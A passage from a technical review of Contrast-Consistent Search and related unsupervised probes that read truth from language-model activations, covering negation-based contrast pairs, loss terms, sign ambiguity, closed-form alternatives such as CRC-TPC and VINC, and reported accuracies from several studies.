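Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the failures come from the network more than from the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about a topic and tested them on the negations of the same statements, so the knowledge involved was identical. They tried four kinds of probe, from a simple difference of means to a small neural network, on eight Llama models:

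| Models | Topics on which probes generalised to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

The choice of probe made little difference for the more capable models. Bao and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights to check that the probes weren't creating the truth direction. Probes that had perfectly separated true from false statements about animals in the trained network then did little better than chance.

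The pattern fits Levinstein and Herrmann's poor results, since LLaMA 30b is older than all eight of these models. But Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as generalisation, so a probe could meet their standard and still be of little use. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one.

Whether a probe generalises to negated statements also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, the probes had an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements, which means they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. By the middle layers they generalised well. Of Bürger's two directions, t_P explained about 38%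 of the variance related to truth at layer 7, and t_G about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and after that t_G explained more. Poulis and colleagues therefore think the two directions reflect a stage in processing when the network has matched the city with the country but not yet fully applied the "not".

This complicates the comparison between models. Bao and colleagues chose the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. For Llama 3.1 8B, this was layer 12 or 13, in or near the transition, so some of the failures they attribute to the model might disappear a few layers later. But the layer probably doesn't explain every failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used three of the last eight layers and still got reversed answers.

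A probe may also fail to generalise even when the network contains the information. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found that probes trained on labelled data separated true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly in six base models and their further-trained versions, even where a base model's answers didn't use the distinction. Contrast pairs built with "not" can find that information only if the search includes a layer that contains it.

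### Changing the statement as well as the answer

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, combine the two ways of building pairs. They start with a safe statement, such as "Women excel in leadership roles", and a harmful one, such as "Women are not suited for leadership roles". They add "Yes" and "No" to each, which gives a contrast tuple with four members. They then fit an ordinary CCS probe and examine its four values: s₁ and s₀ for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h₁ and h₀ for the harmful one.

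Agreeing with one statement should amount to rejecting the other, so s₁ should be close to h₀ and s₀ close to h₁. The first measure, polar consistency, is

½[(s₁ − h₀)² + (s₀ − h₁)²] × sign(s₁ − h₁) × sign(h₀ − s₀).

It is near 0 when the values match as they should, and negative when the readout prefers the safe statement with one answer and the harmful statement with the other. The second measure, the contradiction index, is s₁h₁ + s₀h₀. It is high when the readout accepts both statements or rejects both. In the table below, the first two rows are examples from Sadiekh and colleagues, and the last two follow from the formulas if the sign of 0 is 0:

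| Readout | s₁ | s₀ | h₁ | h₀ | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Always gives 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Detects "Yes" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Polar consistency can't expose either of the last two readouts, because its ideal value is also 0. The contradiction index does expose the "Yes" detector. Sadiekh and colleagues warn against relying on one measure and combine these two measures with accuracy at telling safe statements from harmful ones.

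The experiments tested 16 models, with 110 million to 9 billion parameters, on three datasets. The first has 622 pairs, a mix of negations and looser rewordings. The second has 625 pairs meant to differ by negation. In it, "not" appears in about half of the harmful statements and about half of the safe ones, so the word alone doesn't show whether a statement is harmful. The third is a copy of the second with "not" replaced by the meaningless string "ttt".

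Among models with at least 2 billion parameters, accuracy reached 75% in 28% of layers, compared with 1.6% of layers in smaller models. In the larger models' layers with at least 62.5% accuracy, polar consistency and the contradiction index differed by only 0.03 and 0.07 between the mixed and the negated pairs. Replacing "not" with "ttt" changed them by 0.27 and 0.32. Since "ttt" is as easy to spot as "not", this suggests that the probes depended on how "not" changes a sentence's meaning and weren't just detecting an extra word.

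The evidence for coherent readouts is weaker than it may appear. The layers that reached 75% accuracy had a median contradiction index of 0.41, which is closer to the 0.5 of a constant readout than to the 0.17 of the good example. Many of the pairs are also not real negations. For instance, "Men should not show vulnerability" is paired with "Men can show vulnerability and be respected". A readout could also score the safe statements higher because they are more socially acceptable, whether or not the network represents them as true.

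Sadiekh and colleagues use the four-member tuple to examine an already fitted probe, but its equations could also go into the loss. Let n₁ and n₀ be the values for an exact negation with "Yes" and "No". Truth then satisfies s₁ + s₀ = 1, n₁ + n₀ = 1 and s₁ + n₁ = 1. A "Yes" detector breaks the third equation, and a "not" detector breaks the first two. One simple rival satisfies all three equations by giving 1 only to affirmative statements with "Yes" and negated statements with "No". Subtracting a separate mean for each of the four forms would remove it.

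### Practical rules

Exactly one member of each pair should be true. "Dolphins are birds" and "Dolphins are fish" fail this test because both are false. Opposites such as "tall" and "short" can also fail, since a person may be neither. "All swans are white" should be negated as "Not all swans are white", because "All swans are not white" can also mean that no swan is white. Automatic rules make such mistakes often enough that their output needs checking. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) describes a benchmark whose creators generated 126,756 pairs by rule, then reviewed each one for grammar, ambiguity and whether the negation applied to the right part of the sentence. They discarded about 17%, even though they had used only source questions with a single answer.

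Covering several topics with equal numbers of pairs also helps. After Bürger and colleagues removed both t_G and t_P from the activations for statements about cities, a probe could still separate the true statements from the false ones. Some features therefore correlate with truth on only one topic, and a set of pairs mostly about cities could lead the search to one of them. Varying the templates similarly guards against features tied to one wording, provided that the means are computed separately for each template.

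Researchers should also hold out some tuples of a different form from the search. If they fit a readout to questions answered "Yes" or "No", they can test it on plain statements and their negations, where a readout that only detects the word "Yes" would have nothing to detect. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) follows a similar practice with a supervised probe. The researchers fitted a truth direction to statements about cities and Spanish words and their negations, then used it to study what models had learned about the people who use AI. They then negated the claims about users and checked how the readout changed.

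## Fitting a probe to negation consistency

After a researcher writes the contrast pairs and records the language model's activations on them, CCS fits a probe to those activations without using the model again. It doesn't use labels or the answers the model would have given. Fitting is quick because the probe is linear.

### The procedure

For a set of n yes-or-no questions, Burns and colleagues proceed as follows:

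1. Answer each question both ways and record the activations at the last token of each version.
2. Apply mean subtraction to the "Yes" members and the "No" members separately. Call the results x⁺ and x⁻.
3. Apply the same probe to both members, which gives p⁺ = σ(w·x⁺ + b) and p⁻ = σ(w·x⁻ + b).
4. Compute (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)² for each pair and average over the n pairs. This is the CCS loss.
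5. Start from random weights and adjust w and b by gradient descent for 1,000 passes through the data.
6. Repeat the fit from ten random starting points and keep the probe with the lowest loss.
7. To answer a question, average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and check whether the result is above 0.5.

Step 7 takes an average because p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ both estimate the probability that the answer is "Yes", and they rarely agree exactly. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the two estimates are 0.9 and 0.8, and their average is 0.85.

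The average is above 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. Since the sigmoid function always increases, this happens exactly when w·(x⁺ − x⁻) is positive. The constant b cancels out, and doubling every weight doesn't change the sign, so the answers depend only on the direction of w. A probe can therefore answer well even if its probabilities violate negation consistency. For example, if p⁺ is 0.2 and p⁻ is 0.1, both answers are rated as probably wrong, but the average is 0.55, which counts as a "Yes".

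### The two loss terms

The first term in the loss is the squared residual for negation consistency. The second is the confidence term. Here is how they score four pairs of values:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CCS needs the confidence term because nothing else penalises the readout in the second row, which always gives 0.5. The confidence term isn't enough by itself, though. It only requires one of the two values to be near 0, so a probe could satisfy it by labelling every sentence false, as in the third row.

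Burns and colleagues describe the confidence term as a second logical rule, that every statement is either true or false (the law of excluded middle). But the term also penalises reasonable uncertainty. If a network's evidence favours "Yes" by 60% to 40%, a probe that outputs those values has a loss of 0.16 on that pair, while one that outputs 90% and 10% has a loss of 0.01. The values are therefore not reliable as probabilities, and Burns and colleagues list calibrating them among future improvements. In a later discussion, Burns agreed that the confidence term "doesn't seem like quite what we want" and thought that rules about "and" and "or" had a reasonable chance of replacing it.

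### A fit small enough to follow

Consider again the toy network with two activations and the questions about cats and dolphins. Mean subtraction left only the second activation, which is 1 for the correct answer and −1 for the incorrect one. If b is 0, the only number that matters is the weight on the second activation, v. The two values in each pair are then σ(v) and σ(−v), which always add up to 1, so the whole loss comes from the confidence term:

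| v | Value for correct answers | Value for incorrect answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0022 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00004 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0022 |

The loss keeps falling as v grows but never reaches 0, so the probe's confidence depends partly on how long the fit runs and on anything that keeps the weights small.

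The loss is highest at v = 0 and falls in both directions. If the random starting point is slightly above 0, gradient descent increases v and produces a probe that gives high values to correct answers. If it is slightly below 0, gradient descent decreases v and produces a probe that has the same loss but gives high values to incorrect answers.

With thousands of activations, gradient descent can reach many different solutions, some much better than others. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found that CCS doesn't reliably reach a well-performing solution on every dataset. EleutherAI, which worked on a successor to CCS, reports that CCS's performance can vary greatly between runs, datasets and models, so getting a good probe may take many attempts.

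This is why Burns and colleagues use ten starting points. Choosing the probe with the lowest loss requires no labels, but it helps only if lower loss goes with higher accuracy. In Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment, very low losses went with accuracy close to chance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) wanted to know how robust the method was, so in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* they reported the results from all 50 of their starting points. Reporting only the lowest-loss probe would have hidden the variation among these results.

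### When most of the answers are the same

The toy fit worked well because "Yes" was correct for exactly half of the questions. If "Yes" were correct for 99% of them, the second activation would have a mean of 0.98 over the "Yes" members and −0.98 over the "No" members. After subtraction, the typical pair would have values of 0.02 and −0.02 instead of 1 and −1. With v = 3, the probe would give this pair 0.515 and 0.485, for a loss of about 0.235, which is barely better than the loss from a constant 0.5. A feature unrelated to truth that splits the questions evenly could easily get a lower loss.

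Burns and colleagues balanced all of their datasets using the correct labels, so their experiments couldn't reveal this problem. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that CCS may therefore not have been truly unsupervised, and shows that unbalanced training data can make it fail. For example, Canavan and colleagues note that in practice, someone who wants to detect malicious code will probably have examples that are nearly all harmless, and won't know the exact proportion.

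### The downward bias

The confidence term is small when one of the two values is near 0, but a value near 1 does not reduce it. This makes the loss lower for probes whose values are low overall. For example, 0.2 and 0.1 add up to 0.7 less than the 1 they should, and 0.8 and 0.9 add up to 0.7 more. The consistency term is 0.49 for both pairs, but the confidence term is 0.01 for the first and 0.64 for the second, so their total losses are 0.50 and 1.13.

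The same bias affects constant probes. A probe that gives k to every sentence has a loss of (2k − 1)² + k², which reaches its minimum of 0.20 at k = 0.4. The loss is 0.25 at k = 0.5 and 0.40 at k = 0.6, even though nothing about truth makes 0.4 a better output than 0.6.

Farquhar and colleagues correct this by replacing the confidence term with

min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²,

which is low when either value is near 0 or near 1. The consistency term stays the same.

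| p⁺ | p⁻ | Original loss | Symmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.13 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Both versions give the same loss when the two values add up to 1, so the correction matters only for inconsistent pairs. Under the symmetric loss, a constant probe has the lowest loss when it outputs either 0.4 or 0.6.

### Which side is true?

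The last two rows of the table show a deeper problem, which is that opposite answers can have the same loss. The values 0.9 and 0.2 favour "Yes" and their complements, 0.1 and 0.8, favour "No", but both pairs score 0.02 under the symmetric loss. Like the dolphin readout, every probe therefore has a reversed version with the same loss and the opposite answer to every question. A successful fit divides the answers into two groups without showing which group is true.

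The original loss separates the two rows only because of the downward bias. The values 0.1 and 0.8 get the lower loss because they add up to less than 1. If we swap them, the loss is still 0.02, although the values now favour "Yes".

Burns and colleagues suggest using conjunctions, statements joined by "and", to tell which group is the true one. Suppose a probe puts "Cats are mammals" in one group and "Dolphins are birds" in the other. If the grouping is right, exactly one of the statements is true, so "Cats are mammals and dolphins are birds" must be false, and whichever group the probe puts it in is the false group. Similarly, "Cats are mammals or dolphins are birds" must be true. A researcher can therefore identify the groups without knowing which of the two original statements is true.

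The probe will sometimes put a statement in the wrong group. Suppose it is right 71% of the time, half of the statements are true, and its errors are independent. Two statements in different groups then have opposite truth values only 59% of the time. Their conjunction is still false about 80% of the time, because it is also false when both statements are false. A researcher should therefore test many conjunctions and use the majority result. At this accuracy the grouping hardly helps, because two statements picked at random would have a false conjunction 75% of the time.

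Mean subtraction can also remove the difference the test depends on. This happens if a researcher collects only conjunctions that should be false and subtracts their means. Using equal numbers of "and" and "or" sentences avoids the problem, because about half of them should then be true.

The method also requires the network to represent the truth of compound sentences along the direction the probe has found. *CCS on compound sentences* describes about 500 evaluations of this. In Llama 2 70B, probes fitted to simple sentences were unlikely to work on compound ones, and vice versa. Llama 3 70B showed some transfer. The conjunction method may therefore work better in newer models, but researchers would need to check each one.

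Burns and colleagues said only that the method was possible in principle, and their own evaluations used the test labels to choose between the probe and its reverse. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023) used the logic of conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*. Most researchers have used labels instead. For example, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports the better of the two accuracies, and Canavan and colleagues choose the sign that gives the higher AUROC.

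Choosing the sign this way takes very few labels. If a probe is right 71% of the time, checking it against 11 labelled questions will pick the correct sign about 93% of the time. This is easy where people can label a few questions, though it makes the method partly dependent on labels again. For questions that nobody can answer, a researcher would have to choose the sign using easier ones and hope that it stays the same for the harder ones.

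Taking the higher accuracy also raises the score of a useless probe. Random guesses on 400 test questions would average about 52% instead of 50%. A model's direct answers have a definite meaning, so they can score below 50%. The rule therefore gives CCS a slight advantage on datasets where both methods are close to guessing.

### Accuracy in the 2022 experiments

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models that are small and old by current standards. RoBERTa and DeBERTa process a whole text at once and don't normally generate text. GPT-J generates text from left to right. T5 has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the output, and UnifiedQA and T0 are versions of T5 trained further on question answering and other tasks.

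The ten datasets covered film and product reviews, news topics, whether one text implies another, reading comprehension, story endings and common sense. The researchers took 1,000 examples from each, or 500 from the smallest, and used 60% for fitting and 40% for testing.

They compared CCS with two other methods. The first was zero-shot answering, in which they asked each model the question without giving it solved examples and took the answer with the higher probability. Models often favour one answer whatever the question, so the researchers calibrated the results by moving the threshold until each answer came up half the time. Calibration raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%, and like CCS it benefited from the balanced datasets. The second method was a supervised probe fitted to the correct labels, which they treated as an upper bound.

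| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean of these five | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

The mean leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions.

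CCS's 4-point advantage over zero-shot answering is larger than chance would explain, since the standard error of each mean is at most about 0.8 points. But T5 accounts for nearly two-thirds of it. Without T5, the average advantage falls to under 2 points, and CCS did worse than zero-shot answering on RoBERTa. These experiments are therefore good evidence that one can sort answers by correctness using unlabelled activations, but much weaker evidence that doing so beats zero-shot answering.

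CCS was also less sensitive to wording. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompt templates, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot answers. A simpler method, CRC-TPC, which takes the top principal component of the differences within pairs, averaged 70.1%, so the CCS loss may not be the main reason for CCS's accuracy.

### Transfer between datasets and fits on a few pairs

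A probe could do well on one dataset by picking up something peculiar to it, such as a quirk of film reviews. To check this, Burns and colleagues fitted a probe to each dataset and tested it on all the others. In most cases, the probe did about as well as one fitted to the test dataset. Probes fitted to Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than the 71.2% for probes tested on the dataset they were fitted to. They suggest that easy tasks produce a clearer difference between correct and incorrect answers.

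The probes transferred even between tasks with different answer words, such as "Yes" and "No" in one and "Positive" and "Negative" in the other, so they probably did not detect only particular words. Fitting one probe to all ten datasets gave a mean of 71.5%, so a single direction can work for many tasks.

Two details weaken this evidence. The researchers normalised the activations separately for each dataset, so using a probe on a new task required a batch of unlabelled pairs from that task. They also describe choosing the better of the two signs for each test set. If they did so here, a probe that favoured correct answers on reviews and incorrect answers on news topics would still count as transferring well.

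CCS also needed little data. Burns and colleagues fitted probes to 1, 2, 4 or more pairs, averaging the results over 32 random samples of each size. More pairs helped, but a handful was often enough, and a single pair sometimes gave good accuracy, although the results varied widely between datasets. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (2023), which adapts CCS to ranking items, cites eight pairs as enough for good performance.

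The experiment did use some labels, because the researchers chose the template with the highest zero-shot accuracy for each model and dataset. A single pair would be enough only if the means came from a larger set, because the mean of one example is the example itself, and subtracting it leaves only zeros.

Burns and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that truth is easy to find in these models' activations. It also suggests that the loss does little to determine which direction the probe finds, since a vast number of directions would fit a single pair equally well. If the fitted direction is often close to a useful one, much of the explanation must lie in the activations and the search procedure.

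### The misleading prefix

CCS was originally meant to find what a model represents as true even when its answers are false. To test this, Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as that people in the United States live for 10 years, the square root of a banana is 42, and the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates its context should then give more wrong answers, even if its activations still distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

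Most of the models were hardly affected. The exception was UnifiedQA, whose calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

Burns and colleagues point out that this result may not show a probe finding the truth while the model outputs something false. When they replaced the absurd answers with correct ones, the models behaved in much the same way. The prefix may therefore have lowered accuracy because it was unfamiliar, not because UnifiedQA was imitating falsehoods.

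The researchers also looked at which words UnifiedQA ranked as most likely after a film review. Without the prefix, "positive" and "negative" ranked highest. With it, irrelevant words moved up, including many numbers, which resemble the numerical answers in the prefix. The researchers take this as some evidence of imitation. But a model that answers with a number is failing at the task, which is different from internally representing a review as positive and calling it negative.

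The supervised probe stayed accurate too, at 90.1% with the prefix and 89.8% without. The activations the researchers used, which came from UnifiedQA's encoder, therefore still contained information about the right answer. When they used activations from the decoder instead, CCS lost about as much accuracy as the zero-shot answers did. The test supports the modest conclusion that a probe can remain accurate when something disrupts a model's output. It doesn't show that CCS can detect lies, and Burns and colleagues say they didn't test it on models that actively deceive.

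A different experiment gives cleaner evidence that CCS doesn't merely copy a model's answers. Burns and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, and put the word "positive" or "negative" near the start of the prompt, before an Amazon review. There was then no obvious reason for the model's output at the last token to show whether that word was right. Answers based on this output were 71.6% accurate, whereas CCS reached 93.7% using activations at the same token. However, the experiment used only one dataset, which was an easy one.

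### Weak results on models that generate text from left to right

Of the six models, only GPT-J was autoregressive, meaning it processes text from left to right, as nearly all large language models now do. CCS reached only 61.7% on GPT-J, compared with 78.1% for the supervised probe, so the activations contained much information that CCS did not find.

Poor results from one autoregressive model don't show that autoregressive design is the cause. The gap between CCS and the supervised probe was even larger for RoBERTa, which isn't autoregressive. Farquhar and colleagues later got results close to chance from CCS on one topic dataset with T5, even though a supervised probe could solve the task. They also got high accuracy on film reviews with Chinchilla, an autoregressive model with 70 billion parameters, and Bürger and colleagues reached 82% with Llama 3. CCS can therefore work on autoregressive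 models, but its success depends on the model, the dataset and which part of the network the researcher probes.

Bashkansky and colleagues investigated which factors cause the poor performance. They reproduced an improvement for autoregressive models that Belrose and Mallen had found earlier in 2023, and studied the effect of placing several solved examples before the question. They also added a comparison missing from the original experiments, early exiting, which takes a model's answer from an intermediate layer instead of the last one. This intermediate answer is sometimes better than the final one, so a probe that beats only the final answer may add nothing that the model's own prediction machinery couldn't provide.

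## What the loss terms select, and closed-form alternatives

CCS fits its probe to a loss with two terms, but Burns and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy from CRC-TPC, which uses neither. Researchers have since worked out why the two methods agree and which loss term matters more. They have also found ways to replace gradient descent with a direct calculation that gives the same answer every time.

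### The top component of the differences

CRC-TPC is short for contrastive representation clustering via the top principal component. It starts from the same mean-subtracted activations as CCS:

1. Subtract x⁻ from x⁺ in each pair.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the direction w along which these differences vary most.
3. Sort the questions into two groups by whether w·(x⁺ − x⁻) is above or below 0.

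The reasoning is that the members of a pair are almost identical except that one is true and the other false, so the largest remaining difference should relate to truth. Step 3 is the same rule a fitted CCS probe uses to answer questions. As with CCS, the method doesn't show which group is true.

Burns and colleagues noticed a weakness in step 2. A network could store a feature on a scale ten times larger, and later layers could divide by ten, without any change in what the network does. The feature's variance would still be 100 times larger, and CRC-TPC would be more likely to find it. They therefore tried a second version, bimodal salience search, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters. It minimises

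(variance of the values below 0 + variance of the values above 0) / total variance.

Four differences of −2, −1.8, 1.8 and 2 score about 0.006, while −2, −1, 1 and 2 score 0.2. Multiplying all the values by ten changes neither score.

| Model | CCS | CRC-TPC | Bimodal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| DeBERTa | 78.5% | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| GPT-J | 61.7% | 60.8% | 61.9% |
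| T5 | 71.5% | 68.3% | 67.4% |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1% | 78.8% | 80.0% |
| Mean of these five | 71.2% | 70.1% | 70.2% |
| T0 | 77.6% | 65.3% | 79.0% |

The mean scores of CRC-TPC and CCS are closer than their scores on individual models. CRC-TPC did better than CCS on RoBERTa, worse on T5 and UnifiedQA, and 12 points worse on T0.

### Do the pairs do most of the work?

Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, argued that researchers gave the CCS loss too much credit for the method's success and usually hardly mentioned the contrast pairs. Once the pairs exist, standard techniques that make no use of probability or negation are almost as accurate. Emmons put the two alternatives at 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy, using slightly lower accuracies for them than those in the table.

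These percentages look better than they are because guessing already gets 50%. CRC-TPC's 70.1% still represents about 95% of CCS's improvement over guessing, so the loss accounts for little of that improvement.

A test with random directions supports the argument. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) compared several losses on five datasets, using activations from UnifiedQA, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. CCS averaged 71.1% accuracy, while random directions averaged 63.9% and reached 72.9% on DeBERTa. Part of the random directions' accuracy above 50% comes from scoring each probe by the better of its two signs, but this adds only a couple of points to random guessing on a few hundred questions. The rest suggests that truth affects the differences along a great many directions.

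Emmons also pointed to a precedent from 2016, when researchers studied gender in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in older networks. They took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one word's list from the other's, and found that a single component explained most of the variation in the differences. Emmons was cautious about this result because ten pairs is a small sample and the researchers had plotted only selected words.

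Researchers still use negation consistency when they decide to pair "Yes" with "No". Emmons claims that using the property again in the loss adds little.

Emmons suggested that CCS's remaining advantage might come from its constant b, which the other two methods lack. But b cancels out when a CCS probe is used to answer a question, so it could help only by changing the fitted weights.

### Confidence and consistency inside a variance

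CRC-TPC turns out to reward something close to what the CCS loss rewards. For a given direction w, let X = w·x⁺ and Y = w·x⁻. CRC-TPC chooses the w of length 1 that makes the variance of X − Y as large as possible. Writing E for the average over pairs, we can expand this variance as

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY) − (E(X) − E(Y))².

The last term is 0 because mean subtraction makes E(X) and E(Y) both 0. Of the remaining terms, E(X²) + E(Y²) is large when the values are far from 0, which corresponds to confidence, and −2E(XY) is positive when the two members tend to have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Emmons credits this derivation to Nora Belrose, who later worked on EleutherAI's successor to CCS.

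The correspondence is loose, as four possible pairs of values show:

| X | Y | Confidence part, X² + Y² | Consistency part, −2XY | Total, (X − Y)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 3 | 18 | −18 | 0 |
| 31.5 | 28.5 | 1,804.5 | −1,795.5 | 9 |

In each of the first two rows, X and Y are exact opposites, so with b = 0 both rows satisfy the CCS consistency term perfectly. The variance is 100 times larger in the first row than in the second. In the last row, X and Y are nearly equal and have the same sign, so a CCS probe would classify both answers as true or both as false. CRC-TPC still ranks this row above the first because its confidence part is large enough to outweigh its large inconsistency.

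*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) uses the same expansion to explain why CCS and CRC-TPC both tend to find prominent features. Any feature that differs strongly within pairs gets a low CCS loss and a high variance, whether or not it is related to truth.

### Removing one loss term at a time

Stefan Schouten and Peter Bloem tested the two CCS terms separately in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. They used activations from layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, fitted each probe from 30 random starting points, and used the symmetric version of the confidence term. The table gives the mean accuracy on the five datasets where ordinary CCS had worked well:

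| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Cities and countries | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

Removing the consistency term, which expresses the logical property, made little difference, while removing the confidence term lowered scores by at least 26 points on every dataset. The consistency term alone did about as well as random directions did in Fry and colleagues' tests, though those tests used different models.

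The usual explanation for the confidence term is that it rules out the probe that always gives 0.5. Schouten and Bloem therefore tried to rule out that probe in other ways. A linear probe without a constant gives 0.5 everywhere only if its weights w are all 0 or point in a direction along which the data don't vary. The researchers fixed the length of w at 1 to prevent the first case and removed the directions without variation to prevent the second. With consistency as the only loss term, these changes didn't help much, alone or combined. The best result was 77% on the cities data.

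A direction with very little variation is almost as bad as one with none, yet it can have a lower consistency loss than a direction that clearly separates the two members of a pair. Suppose one direction gives X = 0.02 and Y = 0.01 for some pair. The probabilities are 0.505 and 0.5025, which add up to 1.0075, so the consistency loss is about 0.00006. A second direction gives X = 3 and Y = −2.5. Its probabilities, 0.953 and 0.076, add up to 1.028, so its loss is 0.0008, about 14 times as high.

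The confidence term corrects this by favouring values far from 0. If the length of w is fixed, the only way to get such values is to turn w towards directions along which the activations vary strongly. Schouten and Bloem checked this on film reviews by comparing the fitted weights with the principal components of the activations. Probes fitted to consistency alone had almost no overlap with the top components, and ordinary CCS probes had more. Probes fitted to confidence alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first component. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and it is typically below 0.02 for two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional activation space.

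The confidence term alone can work only where truth is already one of the most prominent features. It often is at the answer token, because the researcher wrote the pairs to differ there. The ablation covered only datasets on which CCS succeeds, so it doesn't show that one can safely drop the consistency term elsewhere.

Schouten and Bloem think researchers want relative consistency, meaning that X + Y should be small compared with X and Y themselves, not small in absolute terms. The confidence term achieves this only indirectly, and it still pushes towards high variance even when the intended feature is less prominent.

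### Midpoints and displacements

Fry and colleagues had already proposed a simpler loss that makes the trade-off explicit. For each pair, X − Y is the displacement between the members along w, and X + Y is twice their midpoint. The midpoint-displacement loss is

L = λE((X + Y)²) − (1 − λ)E((X − Y)²),

where w has length 1 and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. With λ = 0, only the displacement counts and the loss gives the same direction as CRC-TPC. Larger values of λ penalise pairs whose midpoint is far from 0.

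They explain CCS's similar trade-off by the shape of the sigmoid, which is steep near 0 and flat far from it. Values of 1 and −1 become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Values of 6 and 4 are just as far apart, but they become 0.998 and 0.982. CCS therefore needs a direction with large displacements and small midpoints to get probabilities that differ.

Fry and colleagues tuned λ in two ways, once to bring the direction close to the CCS direction and once for accuracy:

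| Method | Mean accuracy | Cosine similarity to CCS probes |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 71.1% | 0.78 |
| Midpoint-displacement, tuned to match CCS | 71.8% | 0.63 |
| Midpoint-displacement, tuned for accuracy | 75.6% | 0.38 |
| CRC-TPC | 73.1% | 0.17 |
| Supervised probe | 86.7% | 0.36 |

CCS probes from different starting points had a similarity of only 0.78 to each other, so 0.63 is a close match. The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret because the search for λ used labels. CRC-TPC, which needs no labels, also beat CCS on average here, mostly because of a 9-point lead on DeBERTa. Its directions were quite different from those of CCS, so two probes can have similar accuracy while using different directions.

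Fry and colleagues also argued that researchers should stop treating CCS outputs as probabilities. On one set of yes-or-no reading questions, CCS gave confident values with activations from UnifiedQA's encoder but was right only 52% of the time. With activations from the decoder, it gave values close to 0.5 but was right 98% of the time. Values near 0.5 can still produce accurate answers because each answer depends only on which member of the contrast pair gets the higher value.

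### Adding paraphrases: VINC

EleutherAI used the variance expansion to build VINC, a method with adjustable parts. The name stands for variance, invariance and negative covariance. Variance is the confidence part above, and negative covariance is the consistency part. Invariance adds another property of truth, which is that rewording a statement shouldn't change its truth value.

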